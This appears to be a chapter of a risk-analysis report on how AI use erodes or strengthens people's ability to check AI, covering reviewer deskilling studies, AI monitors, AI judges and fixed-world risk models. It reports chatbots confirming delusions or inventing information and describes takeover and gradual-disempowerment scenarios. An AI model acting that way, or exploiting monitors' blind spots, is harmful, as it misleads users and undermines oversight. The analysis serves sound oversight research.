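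## How using AI changes people's ability to check it

Regulators seldom see the drafts, answers or programs that an AI system produces, so the people who work with the system, such as hospital pharmacists, do most of the checking. Risk analyses often label this checking "human review" and give it a fixed success rate. But using AI changes how much reviewers have to read and how closely they read it, and over time it can also change what they know.

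### What a catch rate is made of

Oversight capacity, or people's ability to check and correct AI systems' work, depends on four things. To catch an error, a reviewer needs usable evidence that something is wrong, has to pay attention to it, needs the skill to recognise the problem, and must be independent enough to overrule the AI. As with the regulator's chance of stopping a dangerous system, the four probabilities multiply:

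catch rate = evidence × attention × skill × independence

The hospital's catch rate fell from 95% to 60% in three years. These invented figures show one way it could have happened.

| Part | What the pharmacist needs | At the trial | Three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable evidence | The patient's prescription record beside the draft | 99% | 98% |
| Attention | Time to compare the two doses | 99% | 80% |
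| Skill | Knowledge that the drafted dose is dangerous | 98% | 85% |
| Independence | Readiness to trust their own judgment over the draft | 99% | 90% |
| All four | | 95% | 60% |

Every part stayed at 80% or higher, yet the pharmacists went from missing 5% of errors to missing 40%. The parts also affect each other. Hurried pharmacists get less practice with difficult cases, and those who are less sure of their knowledge have more reason to defer to the draft.

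When an AI agent works alone for hours, people have to check it mostly from a record of its actions and reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

### When output grows faster than review

Suppose an AI system writes 10,000 changes a month to a company's software, and one in 100 contains a serious flaw. Reviewers catch 90% of the 100 flaws, so ten get through. Two years later the system writes 30,000 changes a month at the same error rate, but the same reviewers have a third as much time for each change and catch only 70% of the flaws. Of the 300 flaws, 90 now get through.

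An analyst who assumed a fixed catch rate would have predicted that 30 flaws a month would get through, a threefold rise. The actual rise is ninefold, because there are three times as many flaws and reviewers miss three times the share of them. The company could easily overlook this, since its reviewers seem to be doing better, catching 210 flaws a month instead of 90. To keep the number getting through at ten, they would have had to catch almost 97% of flaws while working three times as fast.

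Some AI developers' output has grown much more than threefold. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German summary of a letter from the AI Security Institute to Britain's prime minister, gives OpenAI's figures for its own researchers. Each now directs almost six eight-hour days of agents' work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. If a researcher spent two hours a day checking that work, each minute of checking would have covered two minutes of work in January and would have to cover about 24 now.

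The number of hours an agent works is only a rough guide to how much checking people need to do, because a person can often test a finished program much faster than an agent can write it. But a test finds only the problems its designer thought of, so someone has to read the work to find the others.

### Why people come to accept AI output

A pharmacist who finds one dangerous error in 200 drafts has also read 199 that didn't need correcting. It's reasonable to trust the next draft a little more after that, but the added trust can cancel out an improvement in the AI. Suppose a new version halves the error rate to one draft in 400, but the reassured pharmacists catch 80% of the errors instead of 95%. The rate at which dangerous errors reach patients then doubles, from one in 4,000 to one in 2,000.

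People who ask a chatbot personal questions usually have no one else to check the answers, so they have to judge them themselves. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 to study how often such conversations might undermine users' judgment. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgments with the AI's, or lead them to hand over decisions that depend on their own values. Because a transcript rarely shows what a user values or does afterwards, they mainly measured the potential for this "disempowerment" rather than disempowerment itself.

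The potential for false beliefs was the most common of the three at the severe level, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In these, Claude might confirm a delusion or supply invented information. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted or acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users, for example, sent messages Claude had written and later regretted it. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

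The rates also varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with about 5% for health and under 1% for software. Software made up about 40% of all conversations, so a single average would hide the higher rates for relationships and health.

It is harder to establish whether people are becoming more accepting. Among conversations that users submitted with feedback, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. But the kind of user who sends feedback may have changed, and Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a developer who relied on ratings to find bad answers would tend to overlook them.

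### What happened to the colonoscopists

People who use AI can also lose skills, which matters when they need those skills to notice the AI's mistakes. Not every lost skill matters. For example, few sailors with satellite navigation need to steer by the stars.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor who can't find adenomas unaided is unlikely to notice one that an AI system has missed. In late 2021, four Polish centres began using an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen during the procedure. As part of a trial, they switched it off on randomly chosen days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the doctors' work on those days with their work in the three months before the system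 arrived.

Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies done without AI, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so the random switching doesn't make it a randomised test of skill loss. Poland also suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and total colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025), suggested that the heavier workload might explain the fall. Patients in the later period were also slightly younger, but the fall remained after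 Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex.

The size of the fall is also uncertain. Rates fell most at the two centres where they started highest, which would also happen if those centres had begun with an unusually good few months. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, but these were rare enough that the study could have missed a modest decline.

If the effect is real, it also distorts trials of the AI. After the AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with it and 22.4% without it, so a trial run in those months would have shown a gain of about three points. But the same doctors had found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they had any AI. Using the AI on one day may have changed how they worked without it on the next, in which case the trial's comparison group would no longer have been a fixed baseline.

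In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguished automation bias, which is deferring to an AI suggestion even when it is wrong, from "skill reallocation", in which doctors who trust the system to spot growths may put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. Van de Sande and colleagues consider such reallocation harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when the AI fails or misleads. In a reply printed with the letters, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for better trials.

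A Norwegian trial then found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which differs somewhat from the Polish measure.

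| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last periods in either group. The result is less certain for the inexperienced doctors, because three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period. The inexperienced group had also gained well over a year's experience by then, which could have hidden a loss.

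The two studies could both be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when Pedersen and colleagues tested them, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and end after doctors stop using AI. That would reassure a hospital planning to switch its AI off, but doctors at a hospital that keeps it would be in much the same position as the Polish doctors. The speed of the Polish decline also suggests that the doctors were searching less carefully, rather than that they had forgotten how to search. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on AI made the doctors less motivated and focused when they worked without it.

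### Programmers who never learn to find the fault

New workers may fail to gain a skill in the first place. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a randomised trial by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%. Those who had used the assistant did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, the skill that matters most for reviewing what an AI has written. Because the assistant was assigned at random, the trial is stronger evidence of cause than the Polish study, but it covers only one short task.

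In a logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants asked for AI help more often when it was cheaper, and those who asked for it did worse once it was gone. People who found the puzzles hard may have been more likely to ask, so the help might not account for the whole difference.

Workers can also use AI for tasks they were never able to check. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports a survey of 331 Microsoft developers, about 37% of whom described using AI for work that had previously been beyond them. This is a benefit, but a developer who couldn't have written a program may also be unable to tell whether it is safe. The skill term in the catch rate can therefore fall even when no one has lost any skill.

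Nobody yet knows how widespread these effects are. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, while usage records cover millions of people but don't show what they have learned. The paper doesn't treat the current evidence as proof that AI is eroding learning across society. In medicine, the review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study.

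### When AI makes checking better

AI assistance can also help people catch more. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found larger polyps in about eight more colonoscopies per hundred while using it. Training with AI may even have a lasting benefit. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had trained with such a system did better work later, though the study included only six doctors.

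Some checking would be impractical without AI. A person who spent three minutes reading each of the 1.5 million conversations in Sharma and colleagues' study would need 75,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work. Without an AI reviewer, people could realistically check only a small sample.

The benefit of adding an AI monitor depends on whether people catch the flaws it misses. If the monitor finds 60% of the software company's 300 monthly flaws, 120 are left for the human reviewers.

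| Human reviewers' catch rate on the remaining flaws | Flaws that get through |
|---|---|
| 70%, as before | 36 |
| 40%, because the monitor has left the hardest flaws | 72 |
| 25%, because they have also relaxed | 90 |

In the last case, the company is no safer than it was without the monitor. It could be safer if the monitor handled routine faults and reviewers spent the time saved on difficult ones.

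### AI systems that judge AI systems

A fully automated check also has a problem when the judge shares the faults of the system it judges. According to the AI Security Institute, developers typically use one frontier AI agent to monitor another. Language models also stood in for most of the experts in the cyber-attack study described earlier, and Sharma and colleagues used Claude models to rate Claude's conversations.

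Suppose a model answers 1,000 test questions and gets 100 wrong. A second copy of the model grades the answers. It makes the same mistake on 60 of the wrong ones and marks them correct, so it reports an error rate of 4% instead of 10%. Adding ten more copies as graders would produce impressive agreement on the same wrong figure. The process is circular because the evidence for the model's reliability depends on the model already being reliable.

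Simulated experts can have the same weakness. If a language model underestimates what AI can do for an attacker, it may give a low estimate of the risk each time an analyst asks. Running it many times would narrow the range of answers without correcting the error.

People can expose a shared fault by grading a fairly small random sample. If they graded 200 of the 1,000 answers, they would expect to find about 20 wrong, with a margin of error small enough to show that 4% was too low. Rare problems are harder to check, because at a rate of 0.076%, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain fewer than one severe case on average. People would need to read many conversations that the AI had flagged to find false alarms, and a very large number that it hadn't flagged to find misses. Privacy also limits this checking, since Sharma and colleagues did not view any user's data without permission.

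On a separate set of conversations, more than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of the human ratings on a four-level scale ("none", "mild", "moderate", "severe"). This figure alone gives little assurance about severe cases, which are the rarest and most serious, because a judge that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

An AI judge from another developer may share fewer faults with the model it evaluates, though models trained on similar text could still make similar mistakes. Analysts who use simulated experts can ask human specialists some of the same questions and compare the answers, provided the specialists don't consult the same model first. Later events offer a more independent check where harm is frequent enough to count. Testing people without AI can reveal differences in skill that are hidden when they work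 with it. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site and found patterns consistent with AI-free tests admitting people who used AI to support their practice and excluding those who used it to replace practice.

All these checks except later events need people who can still do the work themselves. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI, and schedule regular practice without it. The hospital group could have its pharmacists write some summaries by hand and plant known errors in the drafts they review before any reach a patient. If the pharmacists' catch rate fell from 95% to 85%, the point at which the drafting model stops being worth using, they would miss about 15 of 100 planted errors instead of about five.

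## Whether holding the world fixed understates or overstates risk

The hospital committee's analysis made its drafting model look much safer than it turned out to be. The static model of cyber attacks could make the opposite mistake and overstate the added harm, if defenders eventually catch up. Critics of fixed-world analysis usually have cases like the hospital's in mind, and they conclude that holding the world fixed makes AI risk look too small. Spelled out, their argument has five premises:

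1. How much harm an AI system does depends on the society around it as well as on the system.
2. Deploying AI changes that society.
3. Most of the changes make harm more likely or more severe.
4. People correct the changes too slowly.
5. Risk analyses leave all of this out.

If all five are true, published estimates are too low. Most of the disagreement is about whether the changes are mostly harmful and how quickly people can correct them.

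### Does society matter, and how fast does AI change it?

People who otherwise disagree about AI tend to agree that its safety depends on society. In *At a glance*, a guide to their own essays, Narayanan and Kapoor compare trying to build an AI model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things. A model that writes persuasive emails helps both charities and fraudsters, and how much money the fraudsters get depends largely on how well banks check for fraud.

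A sufficiently powerful AI might make those checks irrelevant, though. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a "decisive" catastrophe in which a single superintelligent system takes over computing, factories and energy supplies faster than anyone can respond. But Kasirzadeh points out that this scenario also assumes the system has extensive connections to the world's infrastructure. People decide what to connect and whether to build the system at all, so social conditions matter even here, at least until the system is running.

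The claim that deployment changes society faces an objection about speed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy but think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies. Later that year, they clarified in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

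Narayanan (2026), in the conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, describes four stages: developers improve their models, companies build products on them, early users try the products, and organisations rebuild their work around the technology. When electricity arrived, factory owners tried simply replacing their steam boilers with electric generators, which didn't work well. It took about 40 years to develop factories that made use of the ability to send power wherever a machine needed it. Narayanan thinks the last stage will take decades for AI and has not really started, even in software engineering. If so, an analyst who holds the world fixed for the next six months is probably making only a small mistake.

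But safeguards can change well before organisations finish adapting, as in the Polish colonoscopy study, where the decline appeared within months. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that attackers can do harm without going through slow organisational adoption. Slow adaptation might even raise risk for a while, if attackers use AI at once while hospitals and power companies take years to reorganise their defences.

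### Gradual disempowerment and accumulating risk

The argument that the changes are mostly harmful relies heavily on two accounts in which each change makes the next one worse. In one, which Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, although no AI system seizes power and none needs a sudden leap in ability.

Kulveit and colleagues think these institutions serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The institutions also need people to function. Even a dictatorship needs human soldiers and police, who may refuse an order to fire on a crowd. AI could remove this need. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

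Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between institutions can spread harm as easily as they contain it. A government might regulate companies that replace their workers, but companies can also influence governments. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence both government policy and public attitudes.

A remedy for one problem can also create another. If a government taxes AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs, those people come to depend on the government just as it has less reason to listen to them.

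In the milder version of this future, people stay comfortable but make fewer and fewer decisions. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

In Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes collapse and permanent damage. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where emissions that each seem minor add up to a serious problem.

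To illustrate this, she imagines the year 2040, after a long period of fake videos, hacked household devices, mass surveillance and job losses. An AI-driven cyber attack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and people who no longer trust the news or their governments riot. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars. An analyst who had assessed the fake videos, the hacking and the job losses separately might have found that none of them threatened civilisation.

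Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more connected, so trouble in one region spreads everywhere, as Covid-19 did. That is true, but the same connections also carried vaccines and medical knowledge. Both accounts describe plausible mechanisms, but neither measures how strong they are. They are therefore better evidence that fixed-world analysis could understate risk than that it does so.

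### What happens when people fight back

*Gradual Disempowerment* and *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* describe a society that slides towards catastrophe with little effective opposition. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this implausible. He argues that both accounts include only feedback that makes things worse, and leave out the balancing feedback that arises when people reinterpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back.

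Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička notes that the workers now under threat are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier generations. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's social protections might cushion job losses, while China's government could control deployment more tightly. A fixed-world estimate could therefore understate the risk in one country and overstate it in another.

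Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk zigzags to allow for local recoveries, and she asks how to recognise when balancing feedback can no longer contain the damage. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest directly, but expect governments with AI-equipped security forces to predict it and shut it down. Both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group include some resistance in their accounts and assume it fails. Jedlička is right that neither examines closely how movements form or when they win.

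The dispute is therefore about how strong the balancing feedback is, and a small difference can matter a great deal. Suppose a society's resilience, meaning the largest shock it can survive, starts at 100 points. Harm from AI removes 10 points a year. People repair a fixed share of the accumulated damage, so they repair more as the damage grows.

| Share of the damage repaired each year | Resilience after 5 years | After 12 years | In the long run |
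|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 66 | 53 | 50 |
| 10% | 59 | 28 | 0 |

The first society levels off at 50, because at that point its repairs restore the 10 points it loses each year. The second falls below 30 in the twelfth year, and from then on a shock of 30 would destroy it, though it could once have survived one easily. People fight back in both societies. History gives good reason to expect some resistance to AI, but it is much harder to predict whether there will be enough.

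### When backlash raises risk

Resistance can also make matters worse. Kasirzadeh describes a spiral in which a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with still more surveillance. Jedlička accepts that a failed uprising can strengthen the people it was aimed at and delay change for decades, and he notes that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived. He also imagines people whose jobs depend on AI forming a political bloc to defend it, so a movement against AI could help create its own opposition.

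Backlash that leads to new rules may move harm instead of reducing it. Paz warns that regulation often pushes risk from visible organisations to less visible ones, where nobody is monitoring it. Suppose 1,000 would-be criminals use a commercial AI model whose developer watches for abuse, and 1% of them succeed in a serious attack. After a public outcry, the government shuts the model down. Four hundred give up, and the other 600 switch to a model they run on their own computers, where nobody is watching and 2% succeed. The number of criminals using AI falls by 40%, but the number of successful attacks rises from 10 to 12.

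Public opposition can also block a technology that would have prevented harm. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give the example of resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. Backlash does lower risk when it slows a dangerous use of AI or wins stronger safeguards, so to judge its effect an analyst has to find out what people are demanding and how those in power are likely to respond.

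Jedlička's proposal leaves open whether holding the world fixed understates or overstates risk. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectation of superhuman AI changes society enough to redirect the technology, possibly before any such AI exists. The prediction might then be self-defeating. But people who expect superhuman AI may also race to build it first, and Jedlička allows that anticipation could speed up development as well as constrain it. He thinks the timing of such upheavals is very hard to predict, so nobody should count on one arriving when it is needed.

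### Can society adapt in time?

People can also prepare for AI without waiting for a revolt. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes a repeating cycle in which a society assesses the risks that AI creates or worsens, identifies possible responses, puts suitable ones into practice and measures whether they work. It defines resilience as a society's capacity to keep doing this. It also acknowledges that AI makes the cycle difficult, partly because change is fast and some uses lead to harm indirectly.

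The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) notes that AI offers safeguards, such as better cyber defence, against threats it may contribute to. This is the strongest objection to the claim that AI's effects on society are mostly harmful, because the same deployment can weaken one safeguard while providing another.

Kapoor and Narayanan find encouragement in the history of computer security. Attackers had a large advantage on the early internet, when 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites. Developers responded by improving browsers and operating systems, releasing fixes faster, and paying people who reported flaws, and society didn't restrict access to computers. Later, automated tools could find flaws on a scale no human could match. Attackers could download these tools for free, but the tools mainly helped defenders, who had fuller access to the systems they were testing.

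Kapoor and Narayanan would take a similar approach to biological weapons. Even with AI's help, an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. They prefer such measures to restricting models because they think openly available models are only months behind the best ones. If so, restrictions would give society a little more time, which it would still have to use to prepare.

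Computer security shows that defenders can catch up, but internet worms did billions of dollars of damage before they did. Companies could learn from each attack because they survived it. Society might not have the same chance to learn if attackers released a dangerous biological virus.

Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that government efforts to build resilience have been underwhelming, partly because many agencies would have to work together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested". Kapoor and Narayanan mostly offer a recommendation, and a risk estimate shouldn't assume that governments have already followed it.

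Their most recent statement puts more emphasis on reform. In November 2026, they and Rishi Bommasani announced a research organisation called STABL. In the announcement, Kapoor and colleagues write that institutions are an important source of stability but need serious changes, and that resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risk. They criticise people who expect superintelligence to overcome every practical obstacle. They also criticise people who make a political version of the fixed-world assumption by treating today's professions and rules as fixed and insisting that AI fit around them.

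Critics have attacked the "normal technology" view on several grounds. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) asks whether AI is normal. By Kapoor and Narayanan's account, he agrees with them that AI will change the job market slowly, but worries that it can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers don't expect. Defenders would struggle to prepare for an ability that nobody had predicted.

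*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about people keeping control doesn't cover superintelligent AI, an idea they consider incoherent as usually described. If they are wrong about that, their argument gives no reassurance about the most dangerous systems. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), Watters, who writes about technology in education, objects to the word "normal" itself and treats applying it to AI as a rhetorical choice.

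Narayanan also says the view holds unless and until there is some discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by leading AI agents, and they take this as evidence that agents can't yet do open-ended research. But judging by METR's findings at Anthropic, AI can speed up research a great deal before it can do the whole job alone, so society could have less time to adapt even without a discontinuity.

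### A model of exposure and capacity

The remaining premise is that risk analyses leave these changes out. Most do, as earlier sections described, although some experts allow for the world's response without saying so. But an analysis that leaves out damage to safeguards may also leave out improvements. For instance, the SaferAI team's cyber-attack model excludes new defences. Critics can reply that analysts often assume existing safeguards keep their full strength, as the hospital committee did, and so miss their decline. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows whether the total risk estimate is too high or too low.

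A simple invented model shows what would settle it. Let the chance of a catastrophe in a given year be

risk = 1% × exposure ÷ capacity

Exposure is how much opportunity for harm AI deployment creates, such as the number of AI agents with access to important computer systems. Capacity is society's ability to prevent that harm. Both start at 1, and exposure doubles every year. A fixed-world analysis keeps capacity at 1.

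| Year | Capacity stays fixed | Capacity falls 20% a year | Capacity grows 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 4% | 6.3% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 8% | 15.6% | 2.4% |
| Chance of a catastrophe within four years | 14.3% | 23.6% | 6.3% |

Each figure in the bottom row is 1 minus the product of the chances of getting through each year safely. With fixed capacity, that is 1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92), or about 14.3%. The fixed-world estimate is about nine percentage points too low if capacity shrinks and eight points too high if it grows.

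More generally, if exposure grows by a fraction g each year and capacity by a fraction k, then

next year's risk = this year's risk × (1 + g)/(1 + k)

Yearly risk rises only when exposure grows faster than capacity. If exposure doubled each year, capacity would also have to double each year to keep yearly risk at 1%, and the total risk over four years would then be 3.9%.

Evidence that AI is getting more dangerous doesn't by itself show that fixed-world estimates are too low. If the analyst has exposure right, the estimate is too low when deployment reduces capacity and too high when deployment increases it. When capacity grows by 50% a year, for example, the fixed-world analysis overestimates the yearly risk, even though that risk more than doubles by the fourth year.

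Deployment can also change exposure, for example when sales of one model pay for a more capable successor. Suppose exposure triples each year instead of doubling, and capacity grows by 50% a year. The ratio of exposure to capacity then doubles each year (3 ÷ 1.5 = 2), as the fixed-world analyst assumed. The estimate of 14.3% is correct because the analyst's errors about exposure and capacity cancel out.

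Whether holding the world fixed understates or overstates risk is therefore an empirical question, and the evidence on institutions and reviewers is mixed so far. The answer could easily differ between risks. For example, the capacity to handle phishing emails, which banks see every day, might grow while the capacity to handle something rarer shrinks.

### When a correction comes too late

Capacity may also fall and then recover. If it drops by 20% a year for two years, as in the model, and a scandal then leads governments to quadruple it for the fourth year, the yearly risks are 1%, 2.5%, 6.3% and 3.1%.

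| Period | Fixed-world estimate | Risk with the late correction |
|---|---|---|
| First three years | 6.9% | 9.5% |
| All four years | 14.3% | 12.3% |

The fixed-world estimate is too low over three years and too high over four. Society ran the extra risk in the second and third years, and the improvement in the fourth can't undo a catastrophe that has already happened. An analyst who looks only at the four-year total would miss this and conclude that holding the world fixed was cautious.

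Timing matters most when harm triggers the correction, as when the Elixir Sulfanilamide poisonings led to stricter US drug law. This kind of balancing loop works well for harms that are small enough to survive and frequent enough to learn from. But it can't prevent the first disaster, so it doesn't protect against one that leaves no chance to recover.

A threshold can hide the danger until a large shock arrives. In the society that repaired only 10% of its damage each year, AI did 10 points of harm every year. If no large shock came, an analyst counting the harm would see nothing unusual in the twelfth year, when the society lost its ability to survive a shock of 30. Kasirzadeh compares such a transition to a glass that shatters under increasing pressure. The warning sign is falling resilience, which is much harder to observe than the yearly harm.

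People can also lose the means to correct mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues worry that whole societies could lose them through gradual disempowerment. The hospital has a small version of the problem, since it needs experienced pharmacists to train new ones. It can still hire some from elsewhere, at a price, but if every hospital had made the same cuts, there might be nobody to hire.

Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, argue that advanced AI could make all these delays more dangerous. They think human societies have survived with contradictory values and badly matched rules partly because events moved slowly enough to leave a margin for error, which AI would remove by speeding events up. This is a theory, and they don't measure how much margin is left. Jedlička, who expects far more resistance than Kulveit and colleagues do, shares some of the worry.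 He warns that humanity's record of correcting itself may reflect survivorship bias, because only societies that survived can look back on it.

Analysts should still be careful about calling a loss irreversible. Kulveit and colleagues think it is currently possible to intervene, and much of what looks permanent, such as lost skills or a badly designed law, can be repaired, though with difficulty. Estimates of these losses should include late corrections, because they still reduce the total harm. If a harm cannot be undone, analysts should count only the corrections likely to be working before it happens.

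## How evaluations can model the feedback

An analyst who accepts that society's capacity to prevent harm will change still has to estimate how much and how fast. Methods range from a list that a committee can write in a few days to an experiment that takes months. It makes sense to start with the quickest method and stop once a better estimate wouldn't change the decision.

Suppose a bank wants coding agents to write changes to its software. When it tests one agent alone, one change in 100 contains a dangerous flaw, such as one that exposes customers' accounts. The bank expects 2,000 changes a month, so it expects 20 dangerous flaws. In a trial, its 40 reviewers catch 90% of such flaws, so two a month would go live. The bank will accept up to five a month, so the agents pass.

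### Writing down what has to stay true

The easiest method is to keep an assumption register, a list of the conditions that an assessment holds constant. Each condition has an indicator to watch and a trigger, the value at which the bank must redo the assessment.

| Condition | Value in the assessment | Indicator | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of changes | 2,000 a month | Release log | 4,000 |
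| Agents' flaw rate | 1% | Experts re-examine a random sample | 2% |
| Reviewers' catch rate | 90% | Known flaws planted among the changes | 80% |

If one condition reaches its trigger and the others stay the same, four flaws a month go live, which leaves a small margin below five. But the conditions can also move together and exceed five before any of them reaches its trigger. With 3,000 changes a month, a flaw rate of 1.5% and a catch rate of 85%, nearly seven flaws go live (3,000 × 0.015 × 0.15 = 6.75). The register therefore needs a fourth trigger for the estimated total.

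The indicators are noisy too. If the bank plants 50 flaws a month, reviewers who still catch 90% will miss ten or more by chance about once in 40 months. Reviewers whose true rate has fallen to 80% will miss ten or more in only 56% of months, so the alarm could easily come a month or two late.

At a workshop reported by Jackson and colleagues, participants wanted analysts to record the evidence behind each assumption and their confidence in it. Participants generally agreed that analysts should update when new evidence appears, such as a novel kind of attack or a much more capable model, and not only on a fixed schedule.

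A register can also keep a safety case up to date after release. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that a safety case covers a given application in a given environment. If the environment changes, the argument may no longer hold. The bank could link each claim in its safety case to an entry in the register. If the catch rate fell below 80%, the claim that reviewers stop most flaws would lose its support, and the bank would have to add a protection or withdraw the agents.

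Safety tests rarely come with a warning that they are out of date. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers keep using benchmarks long after the conditions that made them valid have changed. Software libraries have deprecation notices to warn users off old versions, but benchmarks have no equivalent.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows the risk of reusing safety evidence in a new setting. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Boeing cited a new subsystem's record on a military tanker to regulators as sufficient evidence of its safety. The version on the MAX differed in ways that nobody explained to pilots, and a series of fatal crashes followed. A register would have had to list the features of the tanker that the evidence depended on.

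A register covers only the conditions someone thought to list, and it is useless if nobody measures them. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for surveillance after deployment.

### Several futures instead of one

A register shows that a condition has changed, but not how the change affects the risk. Analysts can prepare by estimating the risk under several possible futures.

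Future warming depends on how societies develop, so climate researchers use five "shared socioeconomic pathways" to describe how population, income, technology and international cooperation could change over this century. Research groups run their models under several of these pathways, which have no assigned probabilities, so readers can see how much a result depends on the kind of society assumed.

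A hypothetical developer has a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Criminals will attempt 10,000 attacks a year with it, and the developer believes it could justify at most 400 successes. It could release the model to everyone at the same time or give defenders access three months before everyone else.

| Future | Successes if everyone gets it at once | Successes if defenders get it first |
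|---|---|---|
| Firms fix flaws quickly, police keep up | 100 | 80 |
| Firms fix flaws quickly, police overloaded | 150 | 120 |
| Firms fix flaws slowly, police keep up | 300 | 200 |
| Firms fix flaws slowly, police overloaded | 600 | 350 |

Giving defenders the model first is acceptable in all four futures, so the developer can choose it without knowing which one will occur. If that option weren't available, the decision would depend on how likely the last future is, so the developer would know to investigate that likelihood.

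The basic climate pathways deliberately leave out new climate policies and the economic damage from climate change, so that researchers can add these separately. Copying this part of the method for AI, by leaving out the effects of deployment, would produce four scenarios that each hold the world fixed. Suppose the worst future has a 10% chance if a developer keeps its model private and a 30% chance if the model is released, because AI-assisted crime overwhelms the police. The developer then has to count that increase as part of the model's effect.

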